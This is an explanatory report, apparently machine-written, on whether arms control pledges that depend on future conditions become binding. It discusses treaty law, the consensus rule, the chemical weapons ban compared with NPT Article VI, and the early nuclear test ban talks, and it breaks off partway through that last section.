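# Do arms control pledges that wait on future conditions ever become binding?

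## What a deferred pledge is, and what counts as binding

Governments often endorse a future ban or limit on a weapon but make it depend on a condition, such as workable inspections or a rival's agreement. The question is whether such arms control pledges ever become binding law. In November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the 128 parties to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons gave experts two years to draft an instrument on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but left open whether it will be binding.

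In this report, a deferred pledge is a state's endorsement of a future binding rule that the state will accept, or that will take effect, only once some condition is met. Judging whether such a pledge has become binding requires some knowledge of treaty law, because diplomats produce several kinds of documents that resemble treaties but create no legal duty.

### How a state becomes bound

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules, which were largely customs that states already followed. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so protocols, conventions and covenants can all be treaties.

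Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference, this by default takes a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption fixes the wording but does not oblige any state to carry it out. States then sign. For most arms control treaties, signature is subject to ratification, the later formal act by which a state consents to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes such a signature as a sign that the state is willing to continue the process. The signature's one legal effect is to oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

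Ratification alone does not make a treaty binding on a state, because the treaty must also enter into force. The treaty's text usually sets the conditions for this, commonly a set number of ratifications or ratification by every state on a list. If the text does not specify, all the negotiating states must consent to be bound. The Vienna Convention calls a state that has consented to be bound a "contracting state", and calls it a "party" once the treaty is also in force for it. Only parties must carry out the treaty. The wait can be long. The Vienna Convention itself was signed in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. Negotiating states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime, though any of them can normally stop doing so by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

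A political declaration requires none of this. Governments make a public promise without accepting a legal obligation, so a state that breaks it damages its reputation and its relations with other states. Such promises are politically binding, but states can reject even a political obligation. In 2025, for example, Russia said it did not consider itself bound by "any political or, even more so, legal obligations" arising from a new global framework on ammunition (quoted in Ebo and Prizeman, 2026, *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs).

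UN General Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations. Confusion arises because the Assembly sometimes adopts a treaty's text by resolution, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013, by 154 votes to 3. That vote settled the text, but each of the 154 states still had to sign and ratify the treaty to become a party.

A conference mandate, a decision that authorises talks and sets out what they may produce, is weaker still. From 2023, the autonomous weapons experts worked under a mandate, reproduced by UNODA (2025), to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. The mandate left the nature of the instrument open. A group can fulfil such a mandate without creating any obligations.

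Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a much-disputed hybrid of a binding duty and a deferred pledge. It commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. This duty is legally binding because the treaty is in force, but a duty to negotiate is weaker than a duty to reach agreement.

### Where states negotiate, and the consensus rule

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the standing forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. Its 65 members include the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. According to UNODA's *Conference on Disarmament*, the members of the Conference and its predecessor bodies negotiated the NPT, the bans on biological and chemical weapons and the 1996 nuclear test ban. The Conference has held no substantive negotiations since then. It acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" in its decision on its work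 for 2022, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

Treaty review conferences are the other regular venue. Every few years, the parties to an existing treaty meet to review how it is working and discuss what to do next. The final document is normally a political commitment, though the parties can also authorise or adopt new treaty text. The NPT's parties have held these conferences since 1975, and the November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons came from a review conference of a different treaty.

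Both venues rely on consensus, which means that no state formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman distinguish this from unanimity, because a state can dislike parts of a text, record its complaints and still let the text through. Rule 18 of the Conference on Disarmament's rules of procedure requires consensus for everything the Conference does, including starting talks. Members treat the rule as giving each of them a veto, and an objector need not give reasons, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, points out. The rule is also hard to remove. The General Assembly prescribed consensus in 1978 and left the Conference to adopt its own rules. *The Conference on Disarmament* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concludes that the Conference adopts those rules by consensus too.

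The rules of NPT review conferences allow decisions without consensus. After a 48-hour delay, the president may call a vote, and a decision passes with a two-thirds majority that includes most of the participating states. No conference has ever adopted a decision this way. According to Ebo and Prizeman, most states think that an outcome without consensus would be politically weak. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, and BASIC, a nuclear policy think tank, sees this pattern as a systemic problem.

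The argument for consensus is that states rarely carry out security measures they opposed, so a text adopted over the objection of the states it concerns may change little. Mexico and others reply that the rule has become a veto that serves a few states. Ebo and Prizeman suggest a compromise in which limits on possessing nuclear weapons need the possessors' consent, while broad majorities may plausibly be enough for some rules about how states fight. Supporters of a treaty can also avoid the consensus rule by taking a text to the General Assembly or convening a separate conference, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, though objectors may then stay outside the treaty.

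Consensus also makes the historical record less reliable. Once one delegation has objected, others that share its view can keep quiet and appear to be in favour. The holdout state (one that withholds consent an agreement needs) may therefore be only the most visible of several opponents, and counts of states "supporting" a treaty may be too high.

### The parts of a deferred pledge

Suppose an imaginary country, Arvania, announces that it supports a legally binding ban on ground-based lasers that blind satellites, and that it will join one as soon as inspectors can tell such lasers from the kind astronomers use.

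Arvania has promised to join a ban but not to help write one, so it could keep its promise while blocking every meeting at which a ban might be drafted. Pledges to negotiate, to vote for a mandate and to ratify are three different promises, though press releases tend not to distinguish between them.

Arvania's condition is that inspectors can tell the lasers apart, but it has not said how often they must be right or how close they may come to the equipment. Two honest experts could watch the same trial and disagree about whether the condition has been met. If Arvania had written "once inspectors have identified the weapon in 19 of 20 blind trials", the pledge would have a trigger, meaning a condition precise enough for outsiders to observe whether it has been met.

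If a pledge does not say who judges whether its condition has been met, the state that made the pledge decides, and that state may gain from delay. Arvania could give the decision to a technical panel. It could also give it to a conference, but under the consensus rule Arvania, like every other member, could block a finding that the condition has been met.

Arvania has not said what it will do while the binding rule is pending, so it may go on building and testing its lasers. It could instead declare an interim restraint, which is a voluntary halt for that period. Without one, the promise can become harder to keep, because there will be more lasers to dismantle later and more people who want the programme to continue.

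Flat refusals, treaties with phased duties, and reservations can look like deferred pledges. In a flat refusal, the state names no condition under which it would change its mind. A refusal is hard to tell from a deferred pledge when a government sets a condition that it expects never to hold. Only its behaviour when the condition comes close can then show which it meant. A treaty with phased duties, such as one that gives its parties ten years to destroy their stocks, already binds them, and the ten years are a term of the obligation. A reservation is a statement by which a state, on signing or joining a treaty, excludes or modifies the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. The reserving state is joining the treaty without accepting those provisions in full, whereas a state with a deferred pledge has not yet accepted the rule at all. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations that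 are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, but no comparable limit applies to the conditions a government may attach to a pledge.

### Kinds of condition

Arvania's condition concerns inspection. Governments have attached others, and the historical cases fall into five groups.

| What the pledge waits on | How a government might put it | Historical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Talks must succeed | "We will negotiate a ban in good faith" | Chemical weapons, nuclear disarmament |
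| Compliance must be checkable | "We will accept a ban once inspectors can catch cheating" | Nuclear tests, biological weapons |
| Named states must join | "The treaty takes effect when these states have ratified" | The nuclear test ban and other treaties with demanding entry rules |
| Scope and linked issues must be settled | "We favour a treaty, provided it covers existing stocks" | Fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs) |
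| A technology must mature | "We will agree rules when the technology arrives" | Landmines, lunar mining, bombing from the air |

The groups differ in how easily outsiders can see whether the condition holds. Anyone can count ratifications, so a list of named states works as a trigger, though it also lets each state on the list hold up the rest. Whether inspection is good enough depends partly on engineering and partly on how much risk a government will accept, and better instruments settle only the engineering. A pledge that waits for talks to succeed has its own weakness, because the pledging state takes part in the talks and helps decide the result. Conditions of scope often come with linkage, the refusal to act on one issue until there is progress on another. Where the condition concerns technology, a state may be waiting for a substitute that lets it give up a weapon, or for an activity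 to become possible before anyone regulates it.

Pledges often mix these conditions. A government may cite inspection in public but care more about a rival's membership, so the table sorts pledges by the condition each government stated.

### Four steps from pledge to obligation

Conversion is the process by which a deferred pledge becomes a treaty obligation. It has four steps: a negotiating mandate, an agreed text, entry into force, and membership by the states that matter most.

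For Arvania's pledge, the mandate would be a conference decision to open talks on a laser ban. If that mandate is for an "instrument" rather than a "legally binding" ban, the drafters are left to decide whether the ban will be legally binding.

States that set out to negotiate a binding agreement can end up adopting a political one. On small arms, they initially envisaged a binding instrument but adopted a political framework in 2001. Suppose the laser talks avoid that and produce a treaty that needs 40 ratifications. Arvania signs, and it ratifies after inspectors pass their trials. Some years later the fortieth state ratifies and the treaty enters into force, so Arvania has kept its pledge and is now legally bound.

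The ban may still do very little. If six countries own such lasers and only Arvania and one other have joined, the treaty does not bind the other four. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is in this position. 122 states voted for its text, it is in force and its parties meet regularly, but none of the nuclear-weapon states took part in the negotiations. Conversion therefore counts as complete only at the fourth step. The states that matter most, normally those that have the weapon or could soon get it, have to be identified in advance. Otherwise an observer can call almost any treaty a success by choosing the states afterwards.

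### How far the cases can be trusted

The cases in the table are hand-picked. They include at least one for each kind of condition, and both pledges that became treaties and pledges that did not. Every case left a long diplomatic record. This makes it possible to follow how a condition worked over years or decades and to see at which step a pledge stopped.

This report does not give a success rate because nobody has a full list of the deferred pledges governments have made. Any set of well-known cases leaves out the forgotten pledges, such as a sentence in a speech that no delegation followed up. Most of those probably went nowhere, so the well-known cases are likely to make deferred pledges seem to become binding more often than they do.

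The cases are also not independent. Nearly all of them involve the same few powers, and several went through the same Geneva forum under the same consensus rule. Negotiators finished the chemical weapons, nuclear test and landmine treaties between 1992 and 1997, just after the Cold War ended. Any feature those three share, such as a workable inspection system or an energetic chair, therefore coincided with unusual cooperation between the United States and Russia, and there are too few cases to fully separate the effects of that feature from those of the cooperation.

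## Promises to negotiate: chemical weapons and nuclear disarmament

Two Cold War treaties each contain a promise to negotiate another treaty. The parties to the NPT of 1968 promised talks on nuclear disarmament, and the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised talks on a chemical weapons ban. The chemical talks led to a treaty that took effect in 1997 and that the United States, Russia and China have joined. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined a treaty banning them. Because the two promises use similar words, comparing them is a way to test how much the wording matters.

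### The two clauses

Until the late 1960s diplomats usually discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both and warned that a separate biological ban might intensify the chemical arms race, according to the official narrative in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*. The United States sided with Britain. It argued that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and that many states kept them to deter or answer a chemical attack and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same.

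In March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies accepted a treaty limited to biological weapons and toxins. The General Assembly commended the text by 110 votes to 0. France abstained, partly because it feared the new treaty might weaken the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, and China called the treaty a "sham" for leaving those weapons out. The drafters had tried to meet such complaints by describing the biological ban in the preamble as a "first possible step" towards a chemical one, and by obliging the parties in Article IX to continue negotiating on chemical weapons.

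| | Article IX, Biological Weapons Convention | Article VI, NPT |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | "continue negotiations in good faith" | "pursue negotiations in good faith" |
| The subject | A ban on developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons, and their destruction | An end to the nuclear arms race, nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament |
| What should come early | "early agreement" | The end of the arms race, "at an early date" |
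| Deadline | None | None |

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentions a treaty only in connection with general and complete disarmament, which means eliminating nearly all weapons and armed forces, not only nuclear ones. For nuclear weapons, it refers to "effective measures". Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention looks slightly firmer on a plain reading, because its parties aim at an agreement on one class of weapon, chemical weapons. Both treaties provide for review conferences, and the biological convention lists the chemical talks among the matters to review. Neither article names a forum for the talks or anyone to judge whether states are holding them properly.

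### What a duty to negotiate requires

The leading ruling on the duty to negotiate concerned a railway between Vilna (now Vilnius) and the Baltic. Fighting in the First World War destroyed a stretch of the line. A Polish general occupied Vilna in 1920, and Lithuania refused to reopen its part of the line until a court or arbitrator had settled who owned the city. This was an early case of linkage. In December 1927 the Council of the League of Nations recommended that the two governments start direct talks, and both accepted. When the talks failed to settle the railway question, Poland argued that Lithuania, by accepting the recommendation, had promised to reach an agreement as well as to talk.

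In *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931), the Permanent Court of International Justice found that the two governments had to open talks and pursue them "as far as possible, with a view to concluding agreements". But it also found that "an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement", so Lithuania did not have to reopen the railway line.

Its successor, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), has since described what good faith requires. Talks must be "meaningful", and they are not if a state insists on its own position "without contemplating any modification". A government that refuses to meet also breaks the duty, but one that bargains seriously and then rejects the final text has complied. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a government is bargaining seriously.

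Many public promises to talk create no legal duty. In 2013 Bolivia, which had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, asked the International Court of Justice to rule that Chile had to negotiate over granting it sovereign access to the sea. Bolivia relied on about ninety years of Chilean statements, including diplomatic notes from 1950, a 1961 memorandum and a 1975 declaration by the two presidents. The Court rejected the claim by 12 votes to 3. According to its *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018), a duty to negotiate arises only if the parties intended to bind themselves in law, and Chile had expressed only willingness, for example "to give an ear to any Bolivian proposal". The Court also found that the statements created no duty when taken together. Judge Robinson, who dissented, thought that the circumstances can turn a statement of willingness into a commitment,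 and that this had happened in 1961 and 1975.

Under the majority's test, a government that declares itself willing to discuss a weapons ban has no legal duty to do so. Articles VI and IX clearly pass the test, because in both the parties "undertake" to negotiate.

The ICJ had earlier read Article VI as requiring more than talks. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges split seven to seven on the main answer, which passed on the president's casting vote, and could not say whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. They then considered Article VI, which the Assembly had not asked about, because they thought disarmament was the best way to end the disagreement. All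 14 judges found a duty to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations, which the Court called an obligation to achieve "a precise result".

That reading has weaknesses. An advisory opinion advises the body that requested it and does not bind states. Article VI contains no word such as "conclude". No state can conclude a treaty alone, so if all the nuclear powers negotiate and fail, it is unclear which of them has broken the duty. In *Remarks of John Burroughs* (2026), Burroughs, an analyst at the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an advocacy group, defends the finding as reasonable. He argues that the NPT clearly names the elimination of nuclear weapons as its objective and that its structure leads there, by stopping the spread of the weapons, ending the arms race and then negotiating their elimination. He also thinks that the duty extends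 to India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty. The Court did not expressly go that far, though its president at the time, Mohammed Bedjaoui, did in a separate declaration. In the Bolivian case in 2018, the Court again cited Article VI as a clause that requires a result.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. In April 2014 it filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Court dismissed all three in October 2016 without ruling on the disarmament claims.

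The reason in the British case, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), was that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands sued. A dispute requires that the other state knew, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant opposed its views. In 2013 the Marshall Islands urged nuclear-weapon states to "intensify efforts" but did not accuse any state of a breach. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, it accused the nuclear-armed states of failing to meet their legal obligations, but Britain did not attend and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong.

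The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote again decided the matter. Vice-President Yusuf objected that the majority had made the respondent's awareness a precondition for a dispute, when the existence of a dispute should be judged objectively. On the majority's reasoning, a state could have avoided the problem by sending Britain a precise complaint before suing. Britain made such a suit harder in 2017, when it amended its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude most disputes about nuclear weapons. No international court has ruled on whether a state has complied with Article VI.

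### How the chemical talks succeeded

Article IX produced little at first. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide to the talks written before they concluded, lists draft treaties from the 1970s and US-Soviet talks between 1976 and 1980, none of which led to a ban. The Geneva disarmament forum did not set up a working group on chemical weapons until March 1980, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists.

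Verification was the main obstacle. In April 1984 US Vice-President George H. W. Bush presented a complete draft treaty in Geneva and explained the problem, as the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984) shows. Chemical shells look like ordinary shells, and a plant that makes chemical weapons looks much like one that makes industrial chemicals. Bush said that states needed to know that others had destroyed their declared stocks and factories, and that the declarations were complete. The Soviet Union had already offered to consider permanent inspectors at the sites where states would destroy declared stocks, but hidden stocks and factories were the harder problem.

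Bush answered with an "open invitation", under which each party would have to open all its military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities to international inspectors at short notice. The United States had asked for effective verification for years, and the proposal made that condition less vague by giving other governments a specific procedure to accept or refuse.

Moscow rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, told the conference in July that the draft had created "major and hopeless tangles", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*. A Soviet booklet from that year, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, dismissed the draft as a ploy to prevent progress. The suspicion had some basis. The state owned nearly all Soviet industry, so the open invitation would have exposed most Soviet chemical plants, while many American plants were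 privately owned. Bush denied any political motive.

He also said that the United States had shown restraint for more than a decade but was preparing for the possibility of producing modern chemical weapons if there was no treaty. The United States resumed production in December 1987.

On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that Moscow now accepted mandatory challenge inspections, under which a party could not refuse another party's demand to inspect a suspect site. Soviet refusal to accept them had been "one of the chief stumbling blocks", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space*. Shevardnadze's speech ended the dispute over whether such inspections should happen at all. That October, delegates visited the Soviet military site at Shikhany to see chemical munitions.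 The United States had already disclosed information about its stockpile, and in February 1989 it ran a trial inspection at a private chemical plant. Several other states, including the Soviet Union, then held trials. These helped to settle how inspectors could check a factory without disrupting its business or exposing its secrets.

Moscow's acceptance also tested whether Washington had meant its condition, and the evidence is mixed. The U.S. Department of State's *Chemical Weapons Fact Sheet* (1988) described the Soviet delegation as more constructive and the American draft as still the basis for the talks. But the Bush administration then carried out a long review without settling on a detailed negotiating position on challenge inspections. In 1991 it dropped its demand for inspections at any time and in any place, and that July the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed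 a joint text on challenge inspections. Under the final treaty, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection but can shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons.

In March 1988, while the talks continued, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed several thousand people. Iraq had for decades been a party to the 1925 ban on their use. The attack made it harder to argue that a ban on use was enough while states could legally keep stocks, and it drew attention to countries other than the two superpowers. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and called for an early treaty. Halabja's effect on the Geneva talks is harder to trace than that of the Soviet concession. When the White House (1991) cited Saddam Hussein's use of chemical weapons against his own citizens, it was to justify tighter export controls.

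Washington's remaining conditions concerned other countries. In September 1989 Bush told the UN General Assembly that the United States would destroy 98% of its stocks within eight years of a treaty taking effect, if the Soviet Union joined. It would keep the other 2% until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. It also wanted to keep the right to retaliate with chemical weapons if an enemy used them first.

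The 2% condition would have been difficult to satisfy. Almost any country with a chemical industry could make such weapons, and the offer included no agreed list of these countries. One hostile government could have kept the condition unmet forever by staying out of the treaty. Until the condition was met, some members would have had a legal stockpile and the rest none, an arrangement many states resent in the NPT.

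In June 1990 Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an accord to stop producing chemical weapons and begin destroying their stocks. According to HISTORY.com's *Superpowers to destroy chemical weapons* (2010), it called for an 80% cut, with inspectors from both countries observing the destruction. The accord eased the two largest possessors' fear that one would disarm while the other did not. It never entered into force, however, and some doubt that it helped the wider talks. An essay from the mid-1990s, published online by The Trench (2018), argues that a global ban seemed less urgent as superpower tension eased, and that the effort revived after the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition troops fought a state that had used chemical weapons repeatedly in the previous decade.

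On 13 May 1991, less than three months after the fighting ended, Washington gave up both conditions. Bush (1991), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, formally renounced the use of chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", from the day the treaty took effect. He also committed the United States to destroying its whole stockpile without waiting for every capable state to join. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, called the decision a unilateral concession and said that, together with the weaker inspection demand, it had put the talks "on the fast track".

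The remaining disputes were mostly about details, though some mattered a great deal to particular delegations. Australia offered a compromise text in March 1992. In June the German chairman of the negotiating committee, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, released a complete draft that combined the compromises already reached with his own wording where delegations still disagreed. Governments then had to judge the whole package and could no longer hold out on one article while the others stayed open. The United States accepted the draft in July, although the earlier Australian text had differed from its positions on several important issues. Von Wagner made further changes to satisfy other delegations. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Fitzwater, 1992) dates the completion of the text to 7 August.

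In January 1993, 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. It needed ratification by any 65 countries to enter into force. By late 1996 it had enough ratifications, and it was due to take effect on 29 April 1997. The US Senate could still keep the United States out by rejecting the treaty, but it could no longer stop the treaty from taking effect.

The Senate approved ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One barred the transfer of samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories for analysis. Another required a search warrant for some inspections if the site's owner refused consent. A 1998 law went further and allowed the president to deny an inspection that might threaten national security. These provisions weakened the inspection system that Washington had insisted on in 1984, but they did not delay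 US membership.

Senators voted down five other conditions, some of which would have made ratification wait for other countries, including Russia and several hostile states. That delay would have turned the US signature back into a deferred pledge. The United States ratified on 25 April, four days before the convention took effect, and Russia followed in November.

The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 parties, and all the stockpiles they declared had been destroyed by July 2023. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators found that it used chemical weapons afterwards. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although disagreement over such inspections had held up the treaty for much of the 1980s.

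### What happened to nuclear disarmament

Nuclear arsenals are much smaller than when the NPT took effect in 1970. The world total fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 in the mid-2020s. Most of the cuts came from treaties between Washington and Moscow or from decisions each government made alone. A 1987 treaty eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, a 1991 treaty reduced their long-range weapons, and New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Some reductions came earlier, without a treaty. Bush told the Geneva conference in 1984 that the American arsenal had been a third larger in 1967 than it was in 1983.

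The nuclear-weapon states count these cuts as progress under Article VI, and the preamble to New START mentions the article. The claim has some merit, since ending the arms race is one of the article's goals. But the two governments negotiated outside the NPT's own meetings, and they limited arsenals that both meant to keep. The limits also depended on treaties that could expire. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, which left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years, according to *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), published by the British policy institute Chatham House. Chatham House also reported that China's build-up was accelerating and that France had announced an expansion of its nuclear programme.

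Frustrated by this record, many states without nuclear weapons decided to negotiate a ban themselves. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted to convene a conference, which adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. The treaty bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its arsenal and then join, or join first and destroy its weapons under an agreed plan with a deadline. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

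Supporters see the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as one of the "effective measures" that Article VI requires. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they would never join. The treaty reached the third step of conversion in little more than four years, whereas the chemical ban took decades, partly because no state with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations to bargain over inspections or retaliation. Those states still object, and the treaty's plan for dismantling an arsenal under international supervision has never been tested.

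The NPT's members have struggled to agree on a review of the treaty. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the fourth and last draft forward for adoption because it lacked consensus. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that the main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

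Apart from this quarrel, the states had already weakened the draft's language on nuclear disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compared the first and last versions. The last still referred to Article VI, but it no longer included passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and a halt to the production of material for bombs, or criticism of states that were expanding or modernising their arsenals. It also left out the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension, agreed in 1995, does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Chatham House found that the five nuclear-weapon states had forced the removal of language calling on them to begin negotiations on disarmament. Article VI already obliges them to pursue such negotiations, so they were refusing to repeat a legal duty in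 a document that would have been only politically binding.

Bad relations between the great powers do not always prevent agreement. Chatham House points to the 1985 review conference, when arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed a reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless worked together to reach a consensus. But it did not turn Article VI into a disarmament treaty, so even an agreed document in 2026 might have achieved little.

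### Does the wording explain the difference?

The drafters of 1972 may simply have written the better promise. Article IX concerns one class of weapon and an agreement to ban it, while Article VI covers three goals of very different sizes. At the 2026 conference, Russia said that efforts towards a world without nuclear weapons should be part of general and complete disarmament. On that view, nuclear disarmament could wait until states were ready to give up most of their other weapons too. Burroughs replies that the 1996 opinion treated nuclear disarmament as a separate duty, but the breadth of Article VI still gives a government that wants delay something to cite.

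The timing suggests that this difference was not decisive. Article IX's wording was the same in 1992, when the talks succeeded, as it had been throughout the 1970s, when they achieved little. In between, Moscow accepted inspections and Washington gave up the right to retaliate. When Bush argued for a ban in 1984, he pointed to the difficulty of verification and reports of recent chemical attacks, and cited the 1972 convention as an example of a treaty without effective enforcement.

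For France and China, being bound by a promise to negotiate does not seem to have made much difference to what their governments did. Neither had a duty under Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention until it joined in late 1984, yet both had delegations in the room when Bush presented the American draft in April 1984. Both accepted Article VI of the NPT when they joined in 1992, and both are now expanding their nuclear forces or planning to.

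The ICJ has treated Article VI as a duty to achieve a result, which is the strongest form a duty to negotiate can take. If legal strength determined success, nuclear disarmament should have had a better chance than chemical disarmament.

A more likely explanation is that states could do without chemical weapons. The United States had argued in 1969 that states kept them to deter or answer a chemical attack. By 1991 it could deter one with overwhelming conventional force and, ultimately, nuclear weapons, so a chemical stockpile added little. Nuclear-armed governments have no stronger weapon to fall back on. Cheating would also matter more under a nuclear ban, because a few hidden warheads could destroy several cities, while a few hidden chemical shells would have much less military effect. The nuclear powers would therefore be giving up more and would need better verification than the chemical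 ban provides.

The end of the Cold War probably helps explain why the chemical talks succeeded when they did, but it cannot explain the difference between the two cases on its own, because the same improvement in relations led to deep nuclear cuts but no ban. Two cases are too few to show how much each of the other differences mattered. A better-written Article VI might have helped a little.

Article VI gives states without nuclear weapons a legal basis for complaint, and it is part of a bargain in which they gave up such weapons. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain if the nuclear powers did not keep theirs. The parties will next review the treaty in 2031.

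## Waiting until cheating can be detected: the nuclear test ban to 1996

From the late 1950s the United States said it would accept a total ban on nuclear tests once it could detect cheating. Tests in the air, in space or at sea are fairly easy to notice from a distance, but a test deep underground may produce only a tremor, and earthquakes produce thousands of similar tremors every year. The condition therefore seemed to be a technical problem, and by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Governments did not agree on the text of a total ban until 1996.

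### The 1958 experts and the argument over inspections

Fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular. In 1954 debris from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. When the Soviet Union called for an end to tests in 1958, President Eisenhower wanted scientists to first work out how to monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the question was political. Eisenhower described technical studies as "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Moscow took this to mean that a treaty would follow the studies, while Washington meant that the studies would show whether a treaty was possible.

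The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They had measurements from only one fully contained underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton and above would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, which he thought could identify 90% of events at five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, 20 to 100 a year. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the experts accepted this compromise and reported that a "workable and effective control system" was feasible. They did not settle whether a country could veto an inspection on its own territory.

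Treaty talks opened on 31 October, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing soon afterwards. By January the Americans had changed their minds about the experts' report. New underground tests in Nevada suggested that the system would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, it was apparent by the early 1970s that the real number was approximately zero.

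Physicists at RAND, an American research institute, then found a way to cheat. They calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavern could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, because the surrounding rock would flex instead of crushing. A US government panel thought the reduction would be closer to tenfold. Soviet scientists asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways of evading it.

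Scientists from the two sides met again in late 1959 and divided along national lines. Barth found that no Soviet scientist defended the American seismograph and no American scientist criticised it. Each side also fitted its own formula to the same few explosions. The American formula gave a one-kiloton test a magnitude of 3.65, while the Soviet formula gave 4.2. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as large as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet scientists expected 3,000.

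From 1960 the negotiators argued mostly about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The documents give these figures:

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February to March 1960 | About 20 | No quota |
| Spring 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
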